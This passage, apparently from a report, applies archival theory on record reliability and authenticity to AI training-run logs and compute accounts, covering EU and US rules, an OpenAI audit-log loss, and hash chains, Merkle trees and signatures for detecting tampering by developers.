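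**Training-run logs** receive even less attention. Annex XI of the *EU AI Act* (2024) requires a description of the training process and data, but not the log an engineer would use to write it. For models that pose systemic risk, it also requires evaluation results. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer that abandons a run and releases nothing from it therefore has no duty under the Act to document it.

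**Compute accounts** have the most detailed template, the *Model Documentation Form*. It has fields for the provider's legal name, the document's version and the date of its last update, but none for a signature or the name of a responsible officer. A developer enters the training time in calendar days and chip-days, the "measured or estimated" computation, and the method of measurement. The developer provides evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint, only "where available".

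Even the compute figures may be too coarse. The version for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gives compute to at least two significant figures, while national authorities receive only the order of magnitude. Rounded to two figures, the example's 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes 1.0 × 10²⁵, so a reader could not tell from the minimum entry whether the run had crossed the threshold.

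Signatories to the code of practice promise to control the documented information for quality and integrity and to protect it from "unintended alterations". This covers a disk failure or a careless edit but does not mention deliberate changes by the company. A company must also keep its stated compute total for ten years, but the code does not expressly require it to keep the more important record, the scheduler entries from which its staff calculated that total.

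The Digital Omnibus imposes some of the outside duty that Duranti's argument requires. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, though such an order can't recover logs the company has already deleted. The office can also inspect the company's premises and copy its records. A company that gives the office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

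California's law concentrates on published safety documents. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the state's Attorney General can enforce it through civil penalties. PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *SB 53*, lists a report for each new model, reports of serious incidents, and summaries of the risks of internal use, which large developers normally send to the state every three months. Companies write all of these for an audience, and PolicyRisk's summary mentions no form for the logs behind them.

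The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required large developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep that information for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June version is a poor guide to what New York will require. Its requirement to record enough detail for others to repeat the work would suit training runs too.

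### A specimen record of a training run

A developer can prescribe a fuller form for itself, and a regulator or a customer could make that form a condition of doing business. Duranti and MacNeil's "record profile" is a starting point. It is an electronic form that the system generates when somebody sends or closes a record. The profile stays attached to the record and lists its dates, persons, subject, attachments and classification code. The system fills in most fields. In the specimen below, a file for each run opens when the developer approves the run and closes after the run ends.

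| Element | Who supplies it | When | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run number, project code and numbers of related runs | Scheduler | On approval | Internal |
| Purpose of the run and name of the approving officer | Head of training, as author | Before launch | Internal |
| Settings, code version and starting checkpoint | Training program, from the files it loads | At launch | Annex XI requires a description of the process |
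| Data files, with a fingerprint of each and token counts | Data-loading software | At launch, with a list of the files it opened added at the end | Annex XI requires the type, origin and amount of data |
| Chip types, start and stop times, and chip-hours | Scheduler, and the cloud provider for rented chips | As each job ends | Annex XI requires training time and compute |
| Total FLOP, method of calculation and latest calibration test | A named compute officer | Within a week of the end | *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the total and method; calibration is internal |
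| Crashes, restarts and changes of settings, with reasons | Training program for the events, engineer on duty for the reasons | Events immediately, reasons by the end of the shift | Internal |
| Fingerprint of the final checkpoint | Training program | At the end | *Model Documentation Form*, "where available" |
| Time of each entry and time of filing | Record-keeping system | Automatically | Internal |
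| Signatures of the author and a second officer | Head of training and someone outside the training team | On closing the file | Internal |

Several of these choices follow from diplomatic theory. The specimen gives one time for each entry and another for its filing because Duranti and MacNeil do not accept an author's own date as sufficient for an electronic record. They also require the time the author sent the record to an addressee or to the central files. Until then, they class a document saved in its maker's own space as a draft. By that standard, a file of measurements kept in an engineer's home directory throughout a three-month run is a draft for that whole period.

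The deadline for giving reasons reflects the 1995 requirement to make a record within a reasonable time of the facts. Engineers who explain a change of learning rate only after the run has succeeded may sincerely remember a better reason than the one they had. Writing the explanation the same night reduces this risk, because they don't yet know whether the change worked. The second signature applies the old rule of making different people responsible for the same facts, and it gives more assurance if the second officer recalculates the compute total from the scheduler's entries before signing.

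The run number connects the file to the decisions that came before the run. Duranti and MacNeil divide a business procedure into initiative, inquiry, consultation, deliberation, control of the deliberation, and execution. For a large run, these might be a researcher's proposal, small pilot runs, comments from the legal and safety teams, the decision to spend the money, a second executive's approval, and the run itself. If each phase leaves a record under the same number, anyone who later wanted to misstate the run's purpose would have to alter several departments' documents.

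Half the rows in the table, including those for the purpose, the reasons for changes and the signatures, depend only on the developer's internal rules, which it can waive at any time. An outsider should therefore ask for the rules as well as the completed file, and check that the developer adopted the rules before the run started.

### Improvising researchers and the Pittsburgh alternative

The certificates, memos and notarial documents Duranti discusses come from offices where people know who signs what. Research teams often improvise. An engineer may lower the learning rate because the loss looks wrong and record the change only in a chat channel. A critic could object that if reliability depends on settled routine, Duranti's test would class most of such a team's records as unreliable and would not help tell the good ones from the bad.

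Duranti and MacNeil partly allow for this. They treat reliability as a matter of degree and expect organisations to apply their methods selectively, according to each type of record's business purpose and legal requirements. They would judge a private individual's record by its form and not its procedure. A developer could likewise complete the full specimen for large runs and keep only a run number and a settings file for short experiments. But the developer chooses the dividing line, and someone could label a large run an experiment. It would be safer to draw the line by chip-hours than by purpose, and to add together the chip-hours of jobs that continue from one another's checkpoints.

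A rival project at the University of Pittsburgh, run from 1993 to 1996 under Richard Cox and David Bearman, also set out requirements for electronic records that could serve as evidence. In a review of MacNeil's book *Trusting Records*, Williams (2002) contrasted Pittsburgh's "contextual" approach with the University of British Columbia's "document" approach. The Pittsburgh team put less weight on the transaction a document gives evidence of and more on the organisation in which the document arose. Williams thought this context might matter just as much in defining reliability.

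The two teams also reasoned differently. Duranti and MacNeil took their definitions from diplomatics and archival science, and they said the Pittsburgh researchers defined terms to suit their project. The Pittsburgh team justified its requirements by "cultural warrant", roughly what a society's laws and professions already expect of records, and tested them through case studies of American organisations. As a result, the teams did not agree on what a record is. Duranti and MacNeil called the differences "fundamental and, likely, irreconcilable" and left practical trials to show which approach worked better.

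For the change of learning rate, a contextual approach would start from the event and how this team normally documents such events. If engineers always announce changes in the chat channel, the message is the evidence, and software should capture it with the sender, the time and the replies. The diplomatic approach would have the engineer complete an entry in the run's file. The chat message probably reflects the engineer's thinking more faithfully, but to judge it, an outsider has to know the team's customs, and would have to learn them from the people whose records are in doubt. A prescribed entry is easier for an outsider to check. A developer can have both by linking to the saved message in the entry.

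A more direct reply to the objection is that much of a training run is less improvised than the work of any office. Duranti (1999), in *Concepts and principles for the management of electronic records*, recommends building "workflow rules" into the record system, so that it shows the related records only to the person competent for each action and prompts that person to make the right new record at the right time. Developers' software can enforce such rules without exceptions. The launch program can block any job that lacks a run number, an approved purpose or a list of data files. The training program then records the loss at every step in the same format, whereas a human clerk might tire or leave out a bad result.

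The reply works for entries written by software but does little for entries written by people. A launch program can require an entry in the purpose field, but it can't verify that "evaluation" is true. Strict software may also drive people away, as the awkward system at the Canadian operation centre did, and an engineer in a hurry may start a job on machines outside the scheduler's control. Finding such jobs is a problem of coverage that a tidy log will not solve.

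Automation also gives a few people unusual power over the procedure. An engineer who edits the logging code changes every later entry at once, and all of them will still match the template, whereas a chancery clerk could break the rules only one charter at a time, and a colleague might notice. The specimen should therefore include the version of the logging code as well as the training code, and somebody outside the training team should approve each change to the logging code before the next run begins.

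## Authenticity: identity and the presumption of genuineness

Suppose a regulator receives the compute account that puts the example run at 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Apart from whether the figure is right, the regulator needs to know whether this file is the account that the compute officer signed or a version that a colleague later edited. MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust* divides authenticity into identity and integrity. A record's identity depends partly on whether the person who purports to have written it really did. Its integrity depends on whether anyone has altered it since and, if so, whether the alteration changed its essential character, so it can survive some changes, such as conversion to a new file format.

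Even if both questions were answered satisfactorily, the figure would still come from a faulty utilisation counter. In *The Authenticity of Electronic Records*, Duranti and Blanchette make the creator solely responsible for reliability, so nobody who later keeps or examines the account can make it a more reliable statement of fact. Proof of authenticity does establish who is answerable for the figure, because the developer can't disown the account once the regulator has proved that it came from the developer.

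### What identifies a record

A record's identity consists of the names of its author, writer, originator and addressee, the action or matter it concerns, its dates, its archival bond and any attachments. Duranti and Blanchette also include whether the record is a draft, an original or a copy.

InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) lists four kinds of date. The chronological date is when the author or the system compiled the record, the transmission date is when it left the place where it was created, the received date is when it reached the addressee, and the archival date is when the creator officially filed it. The compute officer might compile the account on March 3, email it to the regulator on March 4 and file it on March 20. Someone could have changed the figure in the sixteen days between sending and filing, which would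 be a good reason to compare the two copies. The scheduler data behind the total would be an attachment, which InterPARES treats as part of the record, so an account that arrives without it is incomplete.

An attribute may appear on the face of a record or in its metadata, or a reader may have to infer it from context. For example, a metrics file in one training team's folder has an implied author, but a reader can no longer infer that author once somebody copies the file to a regulator's server. InterPARES worried that archives would need enormous quantities of documentation to recover such basic facts, so it wanted creators to state them explicitly and link them inextricably to the record. The link can be conceptual, so the facts can be in a profile stored elsewhere, provided the profile stays linked to the record through every move.

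The values must also be those in force when the record was made. InterPARES gives the example of a distribution list whose members change. A message sent to "List A" needs the version of the list in force when the author sent it. Model names cause the same problem in deployment logs. A developer may offer customers a name that always points to the newest version of a model. If a log entry contains only that name, it identifies the model only if the developer has kept a dated history of the versions the name pointed to.

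### The eight benchmark requirements

Archivists and courts traditionally presume that records are authentic if the creator relies on them in ordinary business, since a company that depends on its records has a reason to keep them right. InterPARES thought the presumption needed more support for electronic records, because even storing and retrieving a record moves it between systems that may change it. The benchmark requirements set out that support. A.1 covers information about the record, and A.2 to A.8 cover the creator's control over it. The table applies these requirements to a training run.

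| Requirement | What it demands | What would satisfy it for a training run | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Attributes | Every record has explicit, linked statements of its identity, the offices responsible for it, and any annotations or technical changes | A completed profile that the run number ties to each log, checkpoint and data list | The profile; a cloud provider's invoice may confirm some dates |
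| A.2 Access privileges | Only officers with the proper authority can create, change, annotate, move or destroy records | The training program can add entries but the run's engineers can't edit them, and an audit trail lists every change | The permission table and audit trail, as the developer exports them |
| A.3 Loss and corruption | Procedures prevent, discover and correct loss or corruption | Backups, an alarm when expected entries stop, and practice restorations | Written procedures and incident reports; a restoration, if the developer lets the outsider watch |
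| A.4 Media and technology | Records keep their identity and integrity as storage ages and software changes | Scheduled copying to new storage, and preserved loading code for old checkpoints | Notes on each conversion; an old checkpoint that still loads on request |
| A.5 Documentary forms | The creator sets a form for the records of each procedure | A template for the run file and log entries | The template, and whether the files match it |
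| A.6 Authentication | Where law or business needs it, rules state who authenticates which records, and how | A rule that a named officer signs each closed run file | The rule and the signature |
| A.7 Authoritative record | Where several copies exist, procedures identify the official one | A rule that the filed measurements prevail over the dashboard and engineers' downloads | The rule; the other copies only if the developer supplies them |
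| A.8 Transfer | When records leave the active system, procedures determine which documentation goes with them | An archive package with the profile, code version and column definitions | The package, if the outsider receives one |

Several of the requirements apply only if the creator has "effectively implemented" its procedures, so a policy document alone does not meet them. A developer can still meet A.5 without writing a policy, because InterPARES accepts that if an organisation customises an application to carry certain fields, the customised form becomes the required one by default. A developer that configures its experiment-tracking software to require a run number and a purpose has therefore prescribed a form, provided the organisation made that decision and not one engineer.

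### Presumption and verification

The presumption of authenticity grows stronger the more requirements a creator meets and the more fully the creator meets each one. *Authenticity as a Requirement of Preserving Digital Data and Records* (Sanett and Park, 1999) calls authenticity an absolute concept in legal evidence, which either exists or does not. The two positions are compatible because whether somebody altered the compute account is a matter of fact, but a regulator who was not there can only have stronger or weaker grounds for an opinion about it. MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust II* accordingly describes the standard of trust as circumstantial probability rather than certainty.

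Counting requirements is still a crude way to measure probability, and InterPARES assigns them no weights. A developer could do well on A.4, A.7 and A.8, which mostly concern ageing storage, duplicate copies and transfers, while every engineer on the training team shares one administrator password. That serious failure of A.2 should probably outweigh the successes.

The presumption also covers records that nobody has opened, because it rests mainly on the system that holds them. MacNeil points to a similar idea in Canadian law. Courts used to prefer original documents because alterations are easier to detect on them. Amendments to the Canada Evidence Act in 2000 let a party instead prove the integrity of the electronic system that stored a document. MacNeil was unsure whether civil-law countries, which include most of the EU, would accept the principle as readily.

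When the presumption is weak or has too little basis, the examiner has to verify authenticity. That means studying the records themselves, along with reliable information from other sources about how the creator made and kept them. InterPARES lists six methods without claiming that the list is complete, and each has a counterpart for AI developers:

- Comparison with copies held elsewhere or on backup tapes. A business customer's saved exchanges can be set against the developer's deployment log.
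- Comparison with a register of incoming and outgoing records. The regulator's own list of submissions shows which version of a compute account arrived, and when.
- Textual analysis of the content. A log entry dated March that contains a field engineers introduced in June is suspicious, much as later Latin was in the Donation of Constantine.
- Forensic analysis of the medium and script. On the developer's own disks, an examiner may recover deleted files, but rented cloud storage may leave nothing comparable to examine.
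- A study of audit trails, which may show who changed an entry after the run.
- Testimony from a trusted third party, such as an engineer at the cloud provider who assigned the machines.

Verifying a record's authenticity takes far more work than presuming it. An examiner can presume authenticity for thousands of runs after reviewing one permission table, but verification requires comparing copies record by record. A regulator would probably verify a sample of runs, along with any run whose declared compute is just below a threshold.

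### A declaration good for one moment

InterPARES defines "authentication" as a declaration that a record is authentic at a specific point in time, made by a person or body with the authority to make it. People often use the word more broadly, for the whole process of proving something genuine. The declaration can be words or symbols added to the record. A digital signature can support the declaration, and the task force treated such a signature as the equivalent of a medieval sovereign's seal. Network security uses "authentication" more narrowly than InterPARES does, only for proof of identity and of who owns a cryptographic key.

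If the head of training signs a closed run file on May 1, the signature covers the file as it stood that day. If a colleague removed an entry on April 20, the signature covers the shortened version. If somebody changes the file in June, the May signature will no longer match, but anyone who holds the signing key can sign the new version and, unless an outside service supplies the time, backdate that signature to May 1.

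Signatures also become a problem as records age, because converting a signed file to a new format breaks its signature. Duranti and Blanchette report that digital authentication measures hampered long-term preservation. They conclude that the best protection lies outside the record, in tight control over how an organisation makes and keeps its records. This advice is sensible for an archive but less useful to an outsider who distrusts the developer, because it replaces a signature the outsider can check with procedures the developer runs.

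### What the case studies found

InterPARES based the benchmark requirements partly on studies of real systems. Its Authenticity Task Force, which MacNeil chaired, ran four rounds of case studies between spring 1999 and spring 2001. Gilliland-Swetland (2001), in *Understanding the Boundaries of the Electronic Record*, counts 25 in the first three rounds alone, some of them only partly analysed at the time. Duranti and Thibodeau later gave a lower total of 22 working systems, perhaps because the first round included some that were no longer in use. The US-InterPARES Project's *Findings on the Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* (2002) reports that the studies covered government, university and corporate bodies in six countries. The researchers also compared systems that did the same job, to see how much the setting mattered. Sanett and Park mention six registration systems in five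 countries and student records at five universities.

The researchers began with a template of an ideal electronic record, containing every element they knew a record could have. They then interviewed the people who made the records, managed them and ran the computers, often asking the same question in different ways to check for consistency. They also collected manuals, organisation charts and workflow rules. The method therefore relied on staff accounts and organisational documents, and did not include altering a record to see whether anyone noticed.

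Gilliland-Swetland (2002) reports in *Testing Our Truths* that few systems in the first two rounds appeared to hold records close to the template. The researchers found that systems captured identity attributes very inconsistently and that many did not capture some of them, particularly the archival bond. The persons involved were often identified only implicitly. At the symposium where Gilliland-Swetland presented these findings, Yvette Hackett of the National Archives of Canada described the database that serves as the country's legal register of people with Indian status. It had physical security, passwords and audit trails, but did not explicitly identify authors, addressees or archival bonds.

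InterPARES's *Research Questions and Findings of the Authenticity Task Force* reports that organisations employed "few explicit measures" to ensure authenticity. They relied mainly on general, system-wide controls, most commonly access privileges, but also audit trails, backups and rules against changing finished records. According to MacNeil, many creators seemed confident that such controls were enough, and in many cases that confidence was "clearly misplaced". Duranti and Blanchette found that every system containing records met at least two of the eight requirements, which is the one encouraging figure. They also found that most large databases in electronic government and administration could not serve accountability purposes, let alone allow anyone to verify their contents.

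AI developers would probably offer audit trails as their main evidence, so the findings about these trails are especially relevant to them. Several organisations told the task force that audit trails protected their records. The task force could not establish which actions the trails recorded or what details they kept about each one, so it could not judge how much protection they gave. A regulator who hears that a training cluster has "full audit logging" should ask the questions that MacNeil wished the researchers had asked. Can anyone alter the trail? Does it record deletions and changes to metadata and access privileges? Does it identify the individual who acted?

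MacNeil also acknowledged the limits of the diplomatic method. The task force had tried and failed to sort electronic records into types, each with its own authenticity requirements. MacNeil concluded that the template assumed a very traditional idea of a record, and suggested that researchers start from individual systems, as special diplomatics does with individual chanceries. For fluid systems, MacNeil proposed focusing less on whether a record can be changed and more on how well the system tracks changes. That would suit a scheduler's usage table, where corrections are normal and the danger is that one goes untracked.

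### OpenAI's missing audit entries

A loss of audit log entries at OpenAI shows what requirement A.3 means in practice. Organisations that build software on the company's models can consult a log of administrative events, such as creating an access key or inviting a new user. The log does not cover conversations with a model. OpenAI (2026) traces the loss to November 2025, when it split one large service into several smaller ones. One of the new services lacked a correct setting for publishing audit entries, so the entries for everything that had moved to it were lost.

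OpenAI's alerting system missed the problem because an unrelated fault had disrupted monitoring, and the company had no alarm for a fall in the number of entries. It learned of the loss from customers. Engineers opened an incident on the afternoon of February 19, 2026, and deployed a fix a little over two hours later. By then the service had been dropping entries for about three months.

The loss affected 18 types of event, including the creation, alteration and deletion of keys, projects and service accounts. OpenAI asked Azure, its cloud provider, for detailed histories of database changes, but Azure had none, and OpenAI's internal systems had not kept all of them. On February 22 the company began rebuilding entries from the data it still held. It could not recover the "actor" field, which had recorded the user or service account behind each event and details such as the internet address.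 For six types of event it could reconstruct only the latest change to each item.

A.3 requires procedures to prevent, discover and correct loss. OpenAI failed to prevent loss during the migration and learned of it months late, from outside the company. It quickly fixed the problem for new entries but only partly corrected the old ones. The commentary on A.3 recommends regular backups and an audit trail for rebuilding later changes. These would not have helped much here, because a backup can't restore an entry that the software never stored. OpenAI's own remedies fit the failure better. It added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event and is adding the actor's details to its database objects as a second source for recovery.

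The rebuilt entries also fall short of A.1. If an intruder had used a stolen account to create a key in December 2025, the rebuilt entry might show the new key but would not show whose account created it. Each rebuilt entry should also give the date it was rebuilt, so that nobody mistakes it for the original.

Nothing in the account suggests bad faith, and OpenAI published the details itself. The customers could notice the gap because they knew what they had done in their own accounts. OpenAI now advises affected customers to consult their own identity and change-management logs when investigating events from that period. People outside the company have no comparable knowledge of its training runs, so if a faulty setting stopped a training program from recording restarts for a week, none of them could notice the missing entries.

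### When the creator wants to deceive

The developer supplies nearly everything in the table above that an outsider could see. Suppose a company wants a large run to look smaller, and an executive has forty jobs removed from the scheduler's data before the run file closes. The company then completes the profile, gives one officer sole power to edit, backs up the shortened version, uses the official template, signs the file and designates it as authoritative. On paper, it has met A.1, A.2, A.3, A.5, A.6 and A.7. The audit trail that A.2 requires would show the deletions, but the company's administrators can edit the trail too if they control the system it is on.

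The draft Duranti presented to the 2001 symposium would have made this slightly harder, because it required one audit trail of changes to be on a different electronic system from the records. The 2002 commentary still includes the trail but drops the separate system. Even the draft did not require someone other than the creator to run that system.

Defenders of the requirements can reply that InterPARES wrote them for a different situation, in which archives take over records from creators who no longer need them. A patent office handing old case files to a national archive has little reason to falsify them, and the main dangers are neglect, obsolete software and careless migration. Duranti told the symposium that a creator's records are trusted because the creator relies on them, and that this trust weakens once the records fall out of active use because there is less motive to look after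 them. The task force's way of working also supports this reply, since it based its first draft on the methods that creators used to justify confidence in their own records, and then added methods from the earlier University of British Columbia project.

The reply is correct about the purpose, although InterPARES did consider deliberate tampering. Duranti's draft calls for procedures against "intentional or inadvertent unauthorized additions, deletions, or alterations". But when people falsify a log on the leadership's orders, their changes are not "unauthorized", because they have all the authority that the system recognises.

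The requirements can still be useful against such a company because they increase the number of documents that must be consistent with one another. To hide forty jobs, the company must also alter the audit trail, the backups and the profiles of related runs, and persuade the staff who maintain them to keep quiet. A few administrators with a script might change all the files in an afternoon, so the people who remember the jobs may be a greater obstacle than the records.

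A regulator with reason to doubt the developer can therefore rely most on the requirements that outsiders help to satisfy. InterPARES notes that a separate register of records corroborates the attributes in their profiles, and the regulator could keep such a register itself, entering each run's number, purpose and start date before training begins. An outside body could sign the closed file under A.6 and watch a restoration from backup under A.3. If a run still looked doubtful, the regulator would have to turn to verification. The strongest method is usually to compare the record with a copy that the developer can't access, which someone must have made before the dispute began.

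## Integrity: the same message or the same bits

An examiner who compares a log with an outside copy needs a rule for when the two count as the same. Suppose a developer moves its training-run logs to a new database, and every file now lists its columns in a different order from the copy a regulator received a year earlier, though all the numbers and dates agree. The logs still have their integrity under the diplomatic definition, which requires the same message, but not under the cryptographic one, which requires the same bits.

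InterPARES treats a record as complete and uncorrupted if the message it must convey to serve its purpose is unaltered. The stored bits can change, provided that the content and any necessary annotations and elements of form stay the same. The necessary elements depend on the type of record. An authentic copy of an email may need only the text, as long as it clearly gives the author, addressee, receivers and date. An authentic copy of a map must keep the map's colours and the way it presents features, but can be in any of several file formats.

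The cryptographic definition is stricter and requires no judgement about purpose. ANRI (2021), a set of workshop slides from Indonesia's national archives, uses the term "bitwise integrity", meaning that every bit has the same value and position as when the system captured it. In the slides' example, 101 turns into 110 and then 011. Each version has two ones and a zero, but their binary values are 5, 6 and 3. Digital forensics has a definition in between. According to *A Framework for Digital Heritage* (2010), data have integrity if nobody has modified them "without proper authorization". A bit-by-bit comparison, however, flags approved corrections as well as forgeries.

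### Fingerprints

A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, so large files can be compared without checking them bit by bit. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a fingerprint of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. There are more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, so some files must share one, which cryptographers call a collision. But nobody knows a practical way to find two such files. A regulator can therefore keep a 32-byte fingerprint and use it years later to check whether a terabyte of logs has changed.

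### Four changes to a log

Lossless compression with a program such as gzip changes almost every stored bit, but decompressing the log restores the original exactly, so its fingerprint still matches and it passes both tests. Lossy compression discards information. For example, a program that keeps only every hundredth loss measurement may preserve the overall shape of the loss curve but drop the spike that made an engineer restart the run.

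Research on compressed models shows how hard the looser test is to automate. Many people run a compressed version of a published model that stores each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen. A third party usually makes the compressed file, and the original developer's signature does not match it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get the same file. They checked 198 of the most popular repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and none recorded the software environment, which can affect the result. In a closer test of four repositories, they could not reproduce any file in one popular four-bit format from the published descriptions alone. Once they added a compiler setting and, for some models, details of how the publisher had compressed each part, they matched seven of eight files exactly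 on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

Liu and Tsai also tried measuring whether a file was close enough to one produced honestly. Their statistics could detect evenly spread tampering once it affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but missed a targeted edit. Any tolerance wide enough to accept the differences between honestly produced files may also let a forged file pass.

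Migration to a new format causes similar trouble. The old database might store a time as 03:00 in Paris and the new one as 02:00 UTC, which is the same moment in different bytes. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, recommends converting every entry to one standard form before hashing it, with fixed rules for field order, character encoding, time stamps and attachments, so that two systems holding the same entry calculate the same fingerprint. This works only for differences that somebody foresaw, and some conversions do change the message. If a converter rounds the example run's utilisation from 0.385 to 0.39, the total rises from 9.98 × 10²⁴ to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP and crosses the EU's threshold, so the third decimal place is an essential part of that compute account.

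When an archive reproduces a record, InterPARES requires it to document the date, the person responsible, the relationship between the old and new versions, and the effect on form and content. A developer could put the same details in a signed conversion record, along with both files' fingerprints and the converter's version. An outsider could then rerun the conversion if the developer had kept the old file, but would otherwise have to trust the developer that the conversion was faithful.

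Redacting a log for privacy changes its fingerprint, but whether the message survives depends on what the reader needs the log for. A regulator can still use a deployment log without names or conversations to see which model version served each request, but a user can't use it to prove what the chatbot said. In *Mandato*, a design for controlling AI agents, Racioppi (2026) proposes putting only a fingerprint of each private value into the log entry. The developer can store the value elsewhere and later delete it without changing the log, or show it to an auditor, who checks it against the fingerprint. Names and account numbers are easy to guess, and anyone can check a guess by hashing it, so the software should add a long random number to each value before hashing it.

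A summary fails both tests. If a developer replaces a month of entries with daily totals, it has made a new record with its own author and date, and nobody can recover the original message from the totals. The summary should include the original log's fingerprint, but the fingerprint is useful only if the developer also keeps that log.

### Signatures and time stamps

A developer that can replace a file can usually replace a fingerprint stored beside it. A digital signature prevents anyone except the signer from replacing both unnoticed. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a mathematically related public key. Software combines the file's fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. Nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes this check without the private key. The check shows which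 key made the signature, but the reader needs other evidence of who controls that key.

The signer can still put any date on the file. To get a trusted time stamp, the developer sends only the file's fingerprint to an outside authority, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. The usual standard is RFC 3161. The time stamp proves that the file existed by the stated time, although somebody may have written it long after the events it describes. Racioppi notes that EU law presumes the integrity of data with a "qualified" time stamp, one from an officially approved provider.

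### A three-entry chain

A log grows all the time, and signing the whole file after every entry would be wasteful. A hash chain instead gives each entry a value that depends on everything before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the entry, H is the hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

SHA-256 values are too long to calculate by hand, so the example below uses a toy hash function, the remainder after dividing by 97. The entries give a run's chip-hours, in thousands, for each of three days, and h_0 is 00. Somebody later changes the second day's figure from 240 to 140.

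| Entry | Original figure | Original chain value | Altered figure | New chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 00240 gives 46 | 240 | 00240 gives 46 |
| 2 | 240 | 46240 gives 68 | 140 | 46140 gives 65 |
| 3 | 180 | 68180 gives 86 | 180 | 65180 gives 93 |

The third value changes even though the third entry does not, and in a longer log, every later value would change too. If the forger alters the figure but leaves the stored values unchanged, an auditor who recalculates the chain will get 65 where the log has 68. But a developer that holds the whole chain can also replace 68 and 86 with 65 and 93, which makes the altered log consistent. A computer can recalculate even a long chain quickly.

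The developer can't do this unnoticed if it deposited the value 86 with someone else on the third evening. That person would see 93 in the new version and know that an earlier entry had changed, though not which one. Depositing only the first evening's value, 46, would not help, because a chain value protects only the entries up to that point.

The toy function has a weakness that SHA-256 avoids. A forger could change the second figure to 143, because 46143 also leaves a remainder of 68, and all the later values would stay the same. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that a forger needs a collision of this kind to make two different logs end in the same value. For logs of equal length, the argument works backwards from the end:

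1. Suppose that two logs have the same final value.
2. Either the hash function received the same input at the last step in both logs, or two different inputs gave the same output, which is a collision.
3. If the inputs were the same, the last entries match, and so do the chain values before them.
4. Repeating this back to the start shows that the logs are identical unless there was a collision somewhere.

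Kao's argument is less secure for logs of different lengths, because working backwards could lead to an entry in the longer log whose chain value equals h_0, which would not be a collision. Finding such an entry should also be infeasible with a good hash function, and depositing the number of entries along with the final value removes the problem.

### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against a chain's final value means recalculating everything after it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. Software hashes each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one value, the root, remains. For a tree of about a million entries, an auditor needs only the entry and 20 fingerprints to recalculate the root. A developer could therefore prove to a court that one conversation belongs to a sealed deployment log without revealing any of the others.

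*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these methods on an artificial log of 10,000 agent actions that had been tampered with at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the final entry, which had no later entry to check it against. Adding Merkle trees caught that edit too. In these trials, however, the forger did not recalculate the later hash values, which a dishonest developer would do.

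In another trial, which came closer to that case, a second recorder wrote an alternative version of the log with its own consistent chain. Checking the chain and the trees detected none of the ten alternative versions, but comparing them with roots that the first recorder had already deposited outside detected all ten.

The full system added little overhead, taking about 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for plain logging, and storing 512 bytes instead of 272. The researchers deposited a root for every hundred entries on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, and estimated the fees at $2.30 per 100,000 entries. At one entry per second, a developer would have 100 seconds to rewrite a batch before its root left the company.

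Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only method that does not require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. They did not test the alternatives, which include time-stamp authorities. A developer and its regulator can easily agree on this before a run starts, so they may not need a blockchain. They would still need a holder who, in Duranti's terms, has no reason to alter the records or let others do so.

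### Signed claims about a model file

Several systems connect statements about training to the finished model, commonly with two open-source tools, in-toto and Sigstore. *Sentry* (2025) describes how they fit together. An in-toto statement lists the files that a claim covers, with their fingerprints, inside a signed envelope. Sigstore records signatures in a transparency log, a list that outsiders can check. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains that Sigstore issues short-lived keys and ties them to identities that people already have, so signers don't need to guard one key for years.

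Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose signing six kinds of training claim:

- the datasets and how the developer sampled them
- the code and configuration
- the software environment
- the main settings, such as the learning rate
- the type of chip and its software
- the start and end times, with fingerprints of the training logs and output files

Each claim includes the fingerprint of the model file, so nobody can pass off a claim about one model as a claim about another. This would solve the problem of the checkpoint called "step_48000" that could come from any of forty runs. But the list contains no chip-hours or FLOP, so it would not replace a compute account. The scheme also does not require an outside signer, so a developer could sign claims about itself. Tan and colleagues planned to measure the overhead but give no results.

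Current signing practice covers less. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the OpenSSF Model Signing specification covers the fingerprints of the files in a model's directory. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. The signature can show that the model is the one NVIDIA published, but not how it was trained.

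AIBoMGen, the restricted platform described earlier, does document the training. It trains models and signs the inventory itself, which engineers call an AI bill of materials. It also signs an in-toto statement with SHA-256 fingerprints of the datasets, model, performance measurements and logs. A reader can later submit a file for the platform to check against the recorded fingerprint.

Vandendriessche and colleagues found that generating the inventory took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds per job on average, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. This added about 3% to the shortest jobs and 0.2% to the longest. They ran these tests on one machine with a consumer graphics card and varied the number of passes over the data. The results are a poor guide to a frontier run, where the software would have to hash far larger datasets and checkpoints.

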